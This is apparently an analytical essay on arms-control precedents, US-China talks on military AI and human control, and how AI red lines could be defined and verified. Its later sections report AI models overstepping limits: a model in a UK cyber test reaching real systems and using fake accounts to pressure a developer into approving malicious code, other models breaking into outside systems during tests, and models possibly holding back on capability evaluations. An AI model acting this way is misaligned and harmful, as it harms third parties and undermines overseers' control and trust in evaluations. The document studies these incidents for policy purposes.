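Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, defended this reading. Article II described a missile defence system as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars, and Sofaer argued that "currently" limited the ban on testing to the technology of 1972. He also relied on a statement attached to the treaty, in which the parties agreed to discuss limits on systems "based on other physical principles" if anyone created them. He reasoned that nobody would have needed that statement if the treaty already covered lasers.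 On his reading, a country could develop and test a laser in space, and needed the other side's agreement only to deploy it.

Supporters of the older, narrow reading replied that "currently" showed the list of parts was only an example, so Article V covered space-based systems of every kind. They argued that the attached statement was still needed because the treaty permitted some defences at fixed sites on land, and without the statement a country might have installed lasers there. Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators, rejected the broad reading, as did most of his delegation. One prominent member, Paul Nitze, came to support it.

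Within days, Secretary of State George Shultz announced that the government considered the broad reading justified but would keep to the narrow one in practice. Senator Sam Nunn reviewed the negotiating record and the Senate's debates and concluded in 1987 that the broad reading was wrong. Congress then refused to pay for tests that the narrow reading prohibited, and the Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading in 1993.

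This dispute arose from a change of opinion in Washington, not from the two governments' original reasons. Reagan disliked relying on the threat of retaliation and wanted room to test an alternative. His opponents could point to the treaty's written purpose. In the preamble, both countries had agreed that limits on defences would help curb the race in offensive arms, and in Article I they had promised not to build a nationwide defence. That made it difficult to argue that they had meant to leave the most ambitious defences untouched.

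#### The American withdrawal

By the late 1990s American officials worried less about a Russian attack than about North Korea, which fired a long-range rocket over Japan in August 1998. Bill Clinton asked Russia to amend the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty so that the United States could build a small missile defence in Alaska, but Russia refused.

The two sides' different reasons probably did matter here. Americans who valued the treaty because it discouraged an arms race with Moscow saw no harm in a hundred interceptors meant for North Korean missiles. Russian officials valued it because it limited American technology, and to them the radars and factories behind those interceptors looked like the start of a larger system. Both governments had wanted the rule as it stood in 1972, but they could not agree on how to change it. Finke expects the same difficulty when the parties to an AI agreement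 have to decide whether to relax it.

On 13 December 2001 Bush gave the six months' notice required to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, citing the danger of missile attacks by terrorists and hostile smaller states. The treaty ended the following June. Some members of the administration had opposed it long before North Korea posed such a danger, so the new threat may have been as much an opportunity to withdraw as a reason for withdrawing.

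Vladimir Putin called the US decision to withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty a mistake but not a threat to Russia. The day after the treaty ended in June 2002, Russia abandoned START II, an agreement on nuclear cuts that had never taken effect. Russia and the United States had already signed another agreement on cuts that May. In 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons designed to get past missile defences and described them as Russia's response to the withdrawal. Critics of the withdrawal accept his explanation. Its defenders reply that both countries' arsenals kept shrinking for years afterwards.

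### The Mine Ban Treaty

The Mine Ban Treaty came out of a campaign against a weapon that keeps killing civilians after wars end. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes how it started. Earlier talks required every country's consent and produced only modest limits. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to bypass those talks and sign a complete ban within fourteen months, and 122 countries did so in December 1997. Members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make or keep anti-personnel mines, and may not attach reservations. Campaigners say members have since destroyed more than 55 million mines.

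The members of the Mine Ban Treaty shared a clear purpose. They wanted to end "the suffering and casualties caused by anti-personnel mines", as the Japanese diplomat who chaired their meetings in 2025 put it in *Statement by the 22MSP President* (Ichikawa, 2025). The United States, Russia and China never joined. American governments argued that they needed mines to defend South Korea.

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. They wanted to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice", according to the Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (2025). Finland followed in April. All five countries border Russia, though Lithuania and Poland do so only through its Kaliningrad region. No country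 had left the treaty before.

A member that withdraws must explain why. The United Nations published the explanations in five notices, *Estonia*, *Latvia*, *Lithuania*, *Finland* and *Poland* (all 2025).

| Country | Joined | Gave notice | Left | Main stated grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Russia's war on Ukraine; need for flexibility |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Russia's disregard for borders; no other weapon can replace mines |
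| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Mines slow and demoralise invaders; Russia uses them against Ukraine, a treaty member |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | Need to prepare for a long, large-scale war |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | An enemy could exploit Poland's restraint |

None of the five governments disputed the humanitarian case for the treaty, but they now gave more weight to military concerns. Lithuania reaffirmed its commitment to the treaty's humanitarian objectives, and Estonia acknowledged their "continuing relevance". In its notice to the United Nations, Poland said, "Our values remain unchanged", but complained of a "military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint".

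The countries leaving the Mine Ban Treaty did not all need mines equally. In March 2025, Estonia's defence minister said the country had no plans to develop, stockpile or use banned mines, and that the region should decide together (Euronews, 2025). But Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines, according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026).

These five governments may never have fully shared the original reason. The Baltic states joined the treaty around the time they entered NATO and the European Union in 2004, when they had much to gain from fitting in. Finland and Poland did not join until 2012. If some of them joined mainly to please their allies, they are weaker evidence of what a shared reason can do. But Latvia and Finland gave up real stocks of mines, which governments rarely do only to please allies.

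#### Leaving before the war

The treaty's exit rule helps explain the timing. If a country is at war when its six months' notice runs out, its withdrawal does not take effect until the war ends. The drafters wanted to stop armies from dropping the ban when they were most tempted to use mines. Delval and Rogers (2026), in *Legality and Reality*, argue that Russia's neighbours left while they still lawfully could, after seeing Ukraine's difficulties. The rule may therefore have encouraged them to leave early.

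Tamar Gabelnick, who directs the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, objects that such treaties exist to limit what armies do in war, which is a fair description of the treaty's purpose. In remarks published by Mines Action Canada (2025), she called it "remarkably bad faith" to leave when war might be coming. The departing governments would presumably answer that they expected an invasion by an army that uses mines freely.

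Ukraine had no lawful way to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The UN notice *Ukraine* (2025) records that Ukraine told the UN it had suspended the treaty from 17 July 2025. According to ReliefWeb, the Ukrainian law relies on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which covers fundamental changes of circumstance. Delval and Rogers find this argument hard to defend, because war is not an unforeseen circumstance for a treaty meant to restrain armies in war. The other members declared in December 2025 that the treaty does not allow suspension. The campaigners' latest annual report, summarised in ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), nevertheless found that Ukraine had been using anti-personnel mines.

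The Mine Ban Treaty still has 162 members, including Lebanon, which joined in the past year. The report counted 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 2025, 84 percent of them civilians. The original reason for the ban is as good as it was in 1997.

### What agreement on reasons could have prevented

Agreement on reasons would have done almost nothing against secret cheating. Soviet diplomats could have endorsed any reason the Americans proposed while Biopreparat carried on. If Soviet leaders sincerely believed that the Americans were cheating, their problem was that they had no way to check. Comparing Biopreparat with the Krasnoyarsk radar helps to isolate the effect of being able to check, because the same government broke a treaty in each case and had signed the two treaties within weeks of each other. The Soviet Union eventually gave up the radar, which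 was visible from space, but continued the germ programme, whose factories were indoors, for about two decades.

Agreement on the reasons for a rule is most useful against reinterpretation, provided the parties write those reasons down. Opponents of the broad reading could appeal to the purpose stated in the missile treaty even when their own government no longer believed in that purpose. More exact wording would have helped more. If the negotiators had explicitly banned testing laser weapons in space, Sofaer would have had very little basis for the broad reading.

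Open withdrawal is harder to prevent. *AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, compares the Soviet germ programme with Japan's departure from the naval treaties of the 1920s, which had capped the tonnage of battleships. It attributes both failures to weak verification and the low penalty for defecting, and concludes that the United States should talk to China about AI but not sign any agreement. This explanation fits the germ programme better than it fits Japan, which gave formal notice in 1934. The commentary itself treats tonnage as something governments could count. Verification would not have kept the United States in the missile treaty or Poland in the mine treaty either, since both governments left openly.

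In both withdrawals, the main new threat that governments cited came from a country outside the treaty, North Korea for missile defence and Russia for mines. Shared reasons could not have removed such a threat, though they might have helped Washington and Moscow agree on a limited exception for North Korean missiles. The mine treaty's members did share a reason, but they had ruled out exceptions, so a government that feared Russia had to keep the whole ban or leave.

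The United States and China could therefore both obey a limit on AI and still lose it because a third country built the forbidden system. They could reduce that risk by including more countries from the start, or by agreeing in advance what each may do if an outsider builds such a system. Such an exception would be easier to write before anyone needed it, since by the time Clinton asked for one, Russian officials were already asking what else the interceptors might be for.

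## The United States, China and human control of military AI

Washington and Beijing have no treaty on military AI, only statements by their leaders. The two governments' accounts of the latest statement, from November 2026, differ on whether it covers military decisions. By contrast, when Washington and Moscow disagreed about lasers in space in the 1980s, they had a signed treaty to argue over.

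### From Geneva to Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping discussed the dangers of AI at Woodside, California, in November 2023. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that Xi seemed serious about opening a line between the two capitals for AI emergencies and approved talks in Switzerland for the following year.

The American and Chinese delegations that met in Geneva in May 2024 wanted to discuss different subjects. Brookings reports that Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department brought technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The Americans wanted to go through the most extreme risks in detail. The Chinese officials wanted the United States to lift its export controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and four people who attended recalled them dismissing runaway AI as an academic concern.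 The two governments did not yet have a practical problem that both wanted to solve.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published the statement in nearly the same words. It is the closest they have come to agreeing on anything specific about military AI, because it concerns a single decision that very few people can take.

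The United States and China did not need the same reasons to agree in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already declared a similar policy in 2022. Chinese leaders insist on the Communist Party's command of the armed forces, which would be reason enough not to hand that decision to a machine, though they did not give that reason there.

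The sentence covers the decision to launch but perhaps not the warning system that alerts a president to incoming missiles. If an AI system wrongly reported an attack, a person would still decide how to respond, but would have a few minutes to do so and would be relying on false information. About 60 governments had endorsed a broader declaration in Seoul that September, which called for human involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use. The United States endorsed it, but China did not.

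According to Brookings, neither government made its restraint depend on the other's, so they negotiated only when and where to announce the Lima statement. If that is right, neither was tempted to break the rule. Such a rule should last, but it is poor evidence that the same governments could keep a rule that either would gain by breaking.

### The 2026 meetings

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 before December. In Beijing in May, they agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed the agreement a few days later, Hong Kong's The Standard reported. One contributor to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum published by Stanford's DigiChina, counted this kind of institution-building among the summit's profound but less noticed achievements.

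The talks began in New York on 20 September, as part of a round of trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions them in one sentence at the end of a report on trade. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led for China and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent for the United States. China's commerce ministry called them the first dialogue on AI under the trade mechanism.

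Bessent told CNBC that he had agreed with He on a formal dialogue and an emergency line. According to 信報財經新聞's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, Bessent hoped to start work on protocols covering runaway AI agents and non-state groups, especially in cyberspace. Caixin's *贝森特称美方提议建立中美AI安全通报机制 将提请峰会考虑* (2026) reports that the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment were not on the agenda for the AI talks. Chinese officials therefore discussed AI safety without the subject that had preoccupied them in Geneva. This suggests that they had some other interest in the talks, although they could still raise chips elsewhere in the same trade negotiations.

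Xi's visit to Washington later that week produced the official announcement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match almost word for word except for the name of the technology. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a communication channel for "SI incidents", while China announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". However, the Chinese government kept calling it AI, as did Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The difference does no harm as long as both governments mean the same technology.

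More seriously, nobody has explained which incidents the channel is for. Berkowitz points out that it is also unclear what each side would tell the other. Suppose an American company loses control of a model, which then breaks into a Chinese company's servers, much as OpenAI's broke into those of the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Bessent thought OpenAI's management was responsible for that case, "not a bunch of agents", and that the laboratories could slow down whenever they liked. An American official who agreed might leave the break-in to the company and its lawyers, while Beijing wondered whether it was under attack.

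The two governments could fix this without discussing their reasons. They might agree, for example, to notify each other within 24 hours of learning that an AI system is running outside its developer's control on computers in the other country. One government could accept that rule because it fears runaway AI, and the other because it fears mistaking an accident for an act of war.

The two sides handled military matters separately. They agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), which also notes that the Chinese statement gave few details. The officials who run the AI dialogue deal mostly with finance and trade, and nothing in the September announcements provided for military participation in it.

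Both governments were positive about the dialogue afterwards. China called it an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Trump was more guarded about what might come of it. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

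The next exchange was due in November. On 10 November Bessent said that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and The Straits Times reported that the two sides would share methods for testing models. Trump and Xi talked for an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. Xinhua's account of their meeting does not mention a separate session of the AI dialogue, and the agreement Bessent praised afterwards was between the presidents. It is unclear whether officials held the November exchange. The dialogue's confirmed results are one conversation in New York, a channel with no published rules for its use, and a promise to continue.

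### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Bessent described the presidents' agreement on CNBC on 20 November. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying they agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he described the shared position more narrowly, as "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He thought rivalry over AI would not affect the agreement, and also said that American laboratories had to stay ahead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

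The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military decisions. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". He had used almost the same words in July to a multinational audience.

Xinhua reports that the two sides "agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship, but that Xi said they "should" ensure human control of AI. In Lima, by contrast, both governments had published the sentence on nuclear weapons as a joint position.

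At least three explanations are possible. Xi may have accepted a military rule in private that Beijing preferred not to publish. Bessent may have applied Xi's general remark about human control to armed forces, which the phrase "AI always remains under human control" logically includes. Or Bessent may have overstated what happened while speaking without a text on a business channel about a subject outside his department. The second explanation requires the fewest assumptions, but the evidence doesn't rule out the others.

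### A hundred targets in an hour

Suppose an AI system picks out targets from drone footage and intercepted calls, and an officer approves a hundred of them in an hour, or one every 36 seconds. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers in Gaza had spent even less time, about 20 seconds, on each person an AI system had marked. The Israeli army rejected this account.

The table applies the Shenzhen wordings to this case and to some variations on it.

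| Case | A human in "any military decisions" (Bessent) | A human in launching a "major military operation" (Bessent) | AI "under human control" (Xi) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer approves each target in 36 seconds | Kept, if a quick approval counts as involvement | Kept | Disputed |
| An officer approves the whole list with one click | Disputed | Kept | Disputed |
| A general orders the offensive, then the AI strikes with no further approval | Broken | Kept | Disputed |
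| An AI-controlled boat fires on a patrol vessel without orders | Broken | Probably not covered | Broken |
| An AI system starts an offensive by itself | Broken | Broken | Broken |

Bessent's two wordings differ most when a general orders the offensive and leaves the rest to the machine. If the rule covers only the launch of a major operation, the army could remove the officer. If it covers any military decision, the officer has to stay. His remark that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" suggests that the officer should stay, but a single strike might not count as "major". These differences all arise within one interview, even before it is compared with the Chinese account.

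Whether the officer satisfies Xi's wording depends on what human control is for. Thirty-six seconds may be enough if the purpose is to keep commanders in charge of their forces, because a commander chose that pace and can change it. But it is almost certainly too short to check the evidence, which the officer would have to do if the purpose is to catch the machine's mistakes before they kill civilians. Two governments that had never discussed their reasons could both approve of "human control" and still disagree about whether this officer has it.

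Shenzhen therefore produced two different statements, an American one about military operations and a Chinese one about AI in general. At most they share the principle that people should stay in control. But every wording rules out the last case in the table, an AI system starting a major offensive by itself. If both governments put that prohibition into a joint text, they would have an agreement on a specific rule. It would be modest, because neither has said it wants such a system, but it would go further than Lima by covering conventional war as well as nuclear weapons.

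A rule for the officer would need more drafting. The two militaries could require a named officer to see the evidence for each target and have the power to reject the target, and they could limit how many targets one officer may approve in an hour. Lawyers might support the rule to protect civilians, while generals might support it to preserve discipline. They would argue about the limit, because the right number depends on which purpose it serves.

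### Summits, votes and who stood aside

Other governments have tried to set rules for military AI in larger forums, but the two biggest military powers have gradually stopped endorsing the results. The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on the responsible military use of AI in The Hague in February 2023, where the United States and China both endorsed a general call to action. In Seoul in September 2024, the United States endorsed a more detailed text, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a set of principles on matters such as human responsibility for AI weapons and clear chains of command, and the United States and China were not among them.

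The general AI summits, by contrast, gained signatories as their texts became less substantive. The military summits may have lost support partly because their texts became more specific, but the American government had also changed, and the new one disliked multilateral texts in general.

The United States issued its own declaration on military AI, which more than 50 countries endorsed from 2023 onwards. China never joined. The first version included a sentence on human control over nuclear weapons, but the American government removed it before other countries signed up.

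Votes in the UN General Assembly also indicate where the two governments stand. In December 2025, more than 150 countries supported a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human involvement. The United States and Russia voted against it, and China abstained. The same month, a majority supported a resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command and control. The United States and Russia also opposed it, and China did not vote for it.

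The American vote is consistent with Washington's declared policy against letting AI launch nuclear weapons, because a government may support a rule and still refuse to let the General Assembly write it or ask for reports on it. But the vote is discouraging for anyone hoping to turn the Lima sentence into a treaty. The United States and China were willing to agree on the sentence with each other, but not to accept a process that would let other countries follow up on it.

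Negotiators have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, under a UN convention that restricts particularly cruel or indiscriminate weapons. A group of government experts received a mandate to draft elements of an agreement and report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so any member, including the United States, Russia and India, can block a text. The mandate also left open whether the result would be legally binding, so even a completed draft would not have banned anything. Some governments and campaigners want to move the subject to the General Assembly so that a single country can't block an agreement. Canada took landmines out of a consensus forum in 1996 for the same reason.

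The Geneva talks also show that a ban on autonomous weapons could easily fail to cover the system used by the officer with a hundred targets. The experts' working description covers systems that identify and attack a target without a person intervening. An officer who presses a button every 36 seconds is intervening, so the system falls outside that description. China proposed a much narrower ban in 2022, under which an autonomous weapon was unacceptable only if it had all five listed features, including that nobody could stop it once it had started and that it could learn to exceed what people expected. Few armies would want such a weapon. American policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to approve each strike.

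### What the dialogue should aim for

American analysts disagree about what the United States should seek from China in these talks, and most of the argument concerns AI in general rather than weapons.

According to Brookings, Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, hopes for agreements that would put some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, thinks the two governments could define red lines as part of a system for managing crises. His list includes AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, model theft and "autonomous military escalation", which is closest to what Bessent described after Shenzhen.

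The Center for American Progress went further and asked both governments to discuss slowing the development of the most advanced models. Before the September talks, it proposed five results: an emergency line, a definition of a "genuine security threat", a working group with a date for its next meeting, a promise to publish research on controlling AI, and a joint statement by the presidents on loss of control. The September announcements included the emergency line and a date for further talks, but not the definition, which both governments need before they can agree on when to use the line.

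Brookings considers even red lines too ambitious for now. It recommends regular exchanges between American and Chinese technical experts on a short list of problems, such as hacking, help with weapons of mass destruction and failures that could damage critical infrastructure. The two sides would not trade concessions, and they would not aim for a treaty "or even shared norms". Red lines might follow once they had built some trust.

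Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment, calls his version of this "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own systems safer because it believed its own security required it, whatever the other did. The talks would help both do this better and make each less likely to assume that the other was ignoring safety. American experts could explain how they test whether a model can evade control, and Chinese officials could explain how they register and test models without slowing their companies down much. Sheehan regards binding agreements as a bonus, and concedes that his approach may not be enough.

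A common objection is that safety talks will teach a rival how to build better AI. Sheehan agrees that a test for a dangerous capability can come close to a recipe for it. As a rule of thumb, he would share a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, since Americans should want even their adversaries to use it. But nobody has a reliable way to estimate those percentages before sharing a technique.

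Acting in parallel makes sense when a country's carelessness mostly endangers itself. A Chinese laboratory that loses control of a model, for example, will probably do its first damage in China. The same self-interest also explains why both governments could endorse human control over nuclear launches. Parallel action works much less well for approving targets. If one army gives its officers ten minutes per target, each can approve six an hour, while an officer on the other side approves a hundred. The slower army then has a strong incentive to speed up, however sincerely it believes in careful review. Only a limit that both armies accepted would remove that incentive, and each would want to know that the other was keeping it. The case for negotiated limits is therefore stronger for weapons than for laboratory safety, although the two governments trust each other least on weapons.

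Supporters of limits and supporters of exchange agree that the United States should not ease chip export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. The Carnegie Endowment rejects any such deal, and Sheehan would walk away if that were all Chinese officials wanted. He argues that a government will not do difficult safety work properly if it does it only as a concession. McGuire wants tighter controls and safety talks at the same time. Brookings adds that Washington should not use the talks to push China away from open-weight models. These positions may look less balanced from Beijing, because they leave chip controls, China's main grievance, out of the talks.

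Other analysts doubt that dialogue will achieve much. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded after the May summit that strategic competition was unchanged and that future meetings would manage tensions and test commitments rather than resolve the main conflicts. The R Street Institute favors talks but no signed agreement. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), an article from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, is more hopeful and credits the same summit with a more pragmatic approach to AI.

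The sceptics' best evidence is how China has treated earlier channels. It suspended several kinds of military talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The American and Soviet navies, by contrast, kept up their annual reviews through the worst years of the 1980s. Beijing seems to treat contact partly as a reward for good relations, so an emergency line is least dependable during a crisis.

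Supporters of the AI channel reply that it requires almost no resources and might be used once when it matters. That is a reasonable argument for setting up the channel, but not for relying on it. Warm relations between the two presidents are not enough either. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December. They could publish one sentence on military AI there, in English and Chinese, and agree to keep the incident channel open during a dispute over Taiwan, which Xi also raised in Shenzhen.

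## Whether a breach of an AI red line could be recognised

American satellites spotted the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, but Soviet officials did not admit until 1989 that it broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The parties to an AI red line would also have to detect a breach and agree that it was one. They would first have to define the line in words that each government understands the same way.

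### Capabilities, behaviour and uses

A red line can forbid what an AI system is able to do, what it actually does, or what people use it for.

The Beijing scientists' red line on cyberattacks is a limit on capability. It says that no AI system should be able to carry out a seriously damaging attack on its own. Testers look for a breach by giving the model hard tasks, and they can find one before anybody gets hurt. But a model that fails the tasks may still have the ability, because it may be holding back or the testers may not know how to get the best out of it. The tasks can also be too easy to show how much a model can do. METR (2026) tried Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. A developer can therefore hardly ever prove that it has kept to a capability limit.

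A rule that AI systems may not break into computers without the owner's permission concerns behaviour, and one confirmed case is enough to show a breach. Britain's AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

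Governments could still disagree about what such a case means. The institute had deliberately left the internet connection on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents in which Claude models got into outside systems during tests whose instructions said they had no internet access. One government might call these incidents mistakes in setting up the tests, while another might call them cases of a runaway AI. A rule could avoid this disagreement by counting every unauthorised entry as a breach, whatever the model believed and whoever made the mistake. But honest accidents would then count too, which would give laboratories a reason to test less or to keep quiet about what they found.

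The Lima statement on nuclear weapons concerns a use of AI. It is the easiest of these examples to define, because it covers one decision, but probably the hardest to check. The AI system itself might be ordinary, so an inspector would have to see how it was connected to the command system, which no nuclear power is likely to show a rival.

### "No AI may improve itself without human approval"

This is a shorter version of part of the first Beijing red line. It sounds clear, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and helps to build its own successors, while people approve the releases. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of AI's help. METR also found that AI cannot yet make "highly significant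 and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it might soon.

A government that fears loss of control could call this a breach, because approval at release comes after the AI has already improved its successor, perhaps in ways people don't understand. If a government mainly fears unauthorised actors, it could consider the same practice compliant, because the authorities know the company, its managers approved the project, and no outsider has obtained the model.

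Both are reasonable readings. The rule doesn't specify what the person must approve, how closely they must look, or whether a model that helps build its successor is improving "itself". More exact wording would let the two governments judge a case without asking what the rule is for, but every version misses something.

| Wording | Current practice | What the wording would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A named person must approve each model before its release | Allowed | Unreleased models that help to build their successors |
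| A named person must approve each training run above a stated size before it starts | Allowed if somebody signs | Better algorithms, smaller runs, and signatures from people who don't understand the run |
| A person must read and approve each change that AI makes to training code | A breach wherever changes go in unread | Ideas that AI suggests and a person types in, and approvals that take seconds |
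| Development must stop if AI makes research more than twice as fast | Disputed | Dangerous progress at a slower pace |

The second and third wordings would serve the two governments best, because an inspector can look for a signature. The third is closer to what a government worried about loss of control wants, but it would slow laboratories far more. Under the third, a person can also approve code without really checking it, like the officer who approves a target every 36 seconds.

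Anthropic's experience suggests that the last wording would cause trouble, even though its number makes it look exact. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company estimated that AI had less than doubled the speed of research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company conceded in a confidential version that the speed might plausibly have more than doubled. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the company's indicators.

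People who knew the company's policy well then disagreed about whether it had crossed its own lines. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that models from July had already crossed an early warning threshold. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had apparently passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Around the same time, Anthropic warned investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI #193*, 2026). The company had also updated its threshold for automated research since its previous risk report.

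None of them was a rival government, and they broadly agreed on why such a threshold was worth having. They differed because nobody can measure the speed of research precisely. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at between about 1.3 and 3 times the earlier rate. A numerical threshold in a treaty prevents disputes only if inspectors can count what it refers to.

### From chips to behaviour

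Computer chips are easier to count than research progress is to measure, and a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is based on them. MIRI is an American organisation that thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably wipe out humanity. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence. They point out that governments could support the halt for reasons other than the risk of extinction, such as fear of mass unemployment or global instability.

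The draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The ban's threshold is a tenth of the one above which European law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. It would rule out new training on the scale of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

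#### Counting chips

The coalition would first locate the existing chips and then track new ones as they left the factories. Scher and colleagues consider this practical because the chips are expensive and specialised, and few companies can make them. Governments would combine company reports, sales records, intelligence, electricity data, whistleblower tips and short-notice inspections.

A rough calculation shows how much a chip count can reveal. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training makes use of 40 percent of that speed, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes

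10²⁴ / (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400) ≈ 29,000 chip-days,

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. That is about a month on 1,000 chips or ten months on 100. A run a thousand times larger would keep 100,000 chips busy for about 290 days. It would be very hard to hide 100,000 chips, which use as much electricity as a small city, but 100 would fit in a few server cabinets. A chip count is therefore good at revealing the largest projects. For projects near the draft's own threshold, it would work only if inspectors could account for nearly every chip.

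#### Checking what the chips do

Counting a country's chips shows the most it could train but not what it is training. Scher and colleagues would therefore monitor what the chips are used for, starting with whether they are running an existing model or training a new one.

Inspectors can estimate the size of a training run in two ways and compare the results. They can multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time. They can also use a common approximation for language models, which multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from) and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 1.7 trillion tokens needs about 10²⁴ operations. If the developer declares that model but the chips' records show five times as many operations, the developer needs to explain the difference.

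Neither estimate measures how dangerous a model is. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that better algorithms and data will make models at the 10²⁴ threshold more capable each year, possibly much more so. METR's work at Anthropic strengthens this worry, because METR "confidently" ruled out growth in training computation as the cause of the company's faster progress. A government could obey the cap while its laboratories built the kind of system the cap was supposed to prevent.

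The draft tries to close this gap by restricting research that leads towards superintelligence. It relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance. These are much weaker tools than chip counts, because a new algorithm may fit on a few pages and AI systems could do some of the research on chips declared as only running an existing model.

#### Reading the records

An inspector inside a laboratory can read the records of what its AI systems did, but there are a great many of them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet, and found three break-ins. It missed a fourth, from January 2026, which it discovered only in August while collecting transcripts for METR. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, using an automatic filter to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found nothing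 else as serious.

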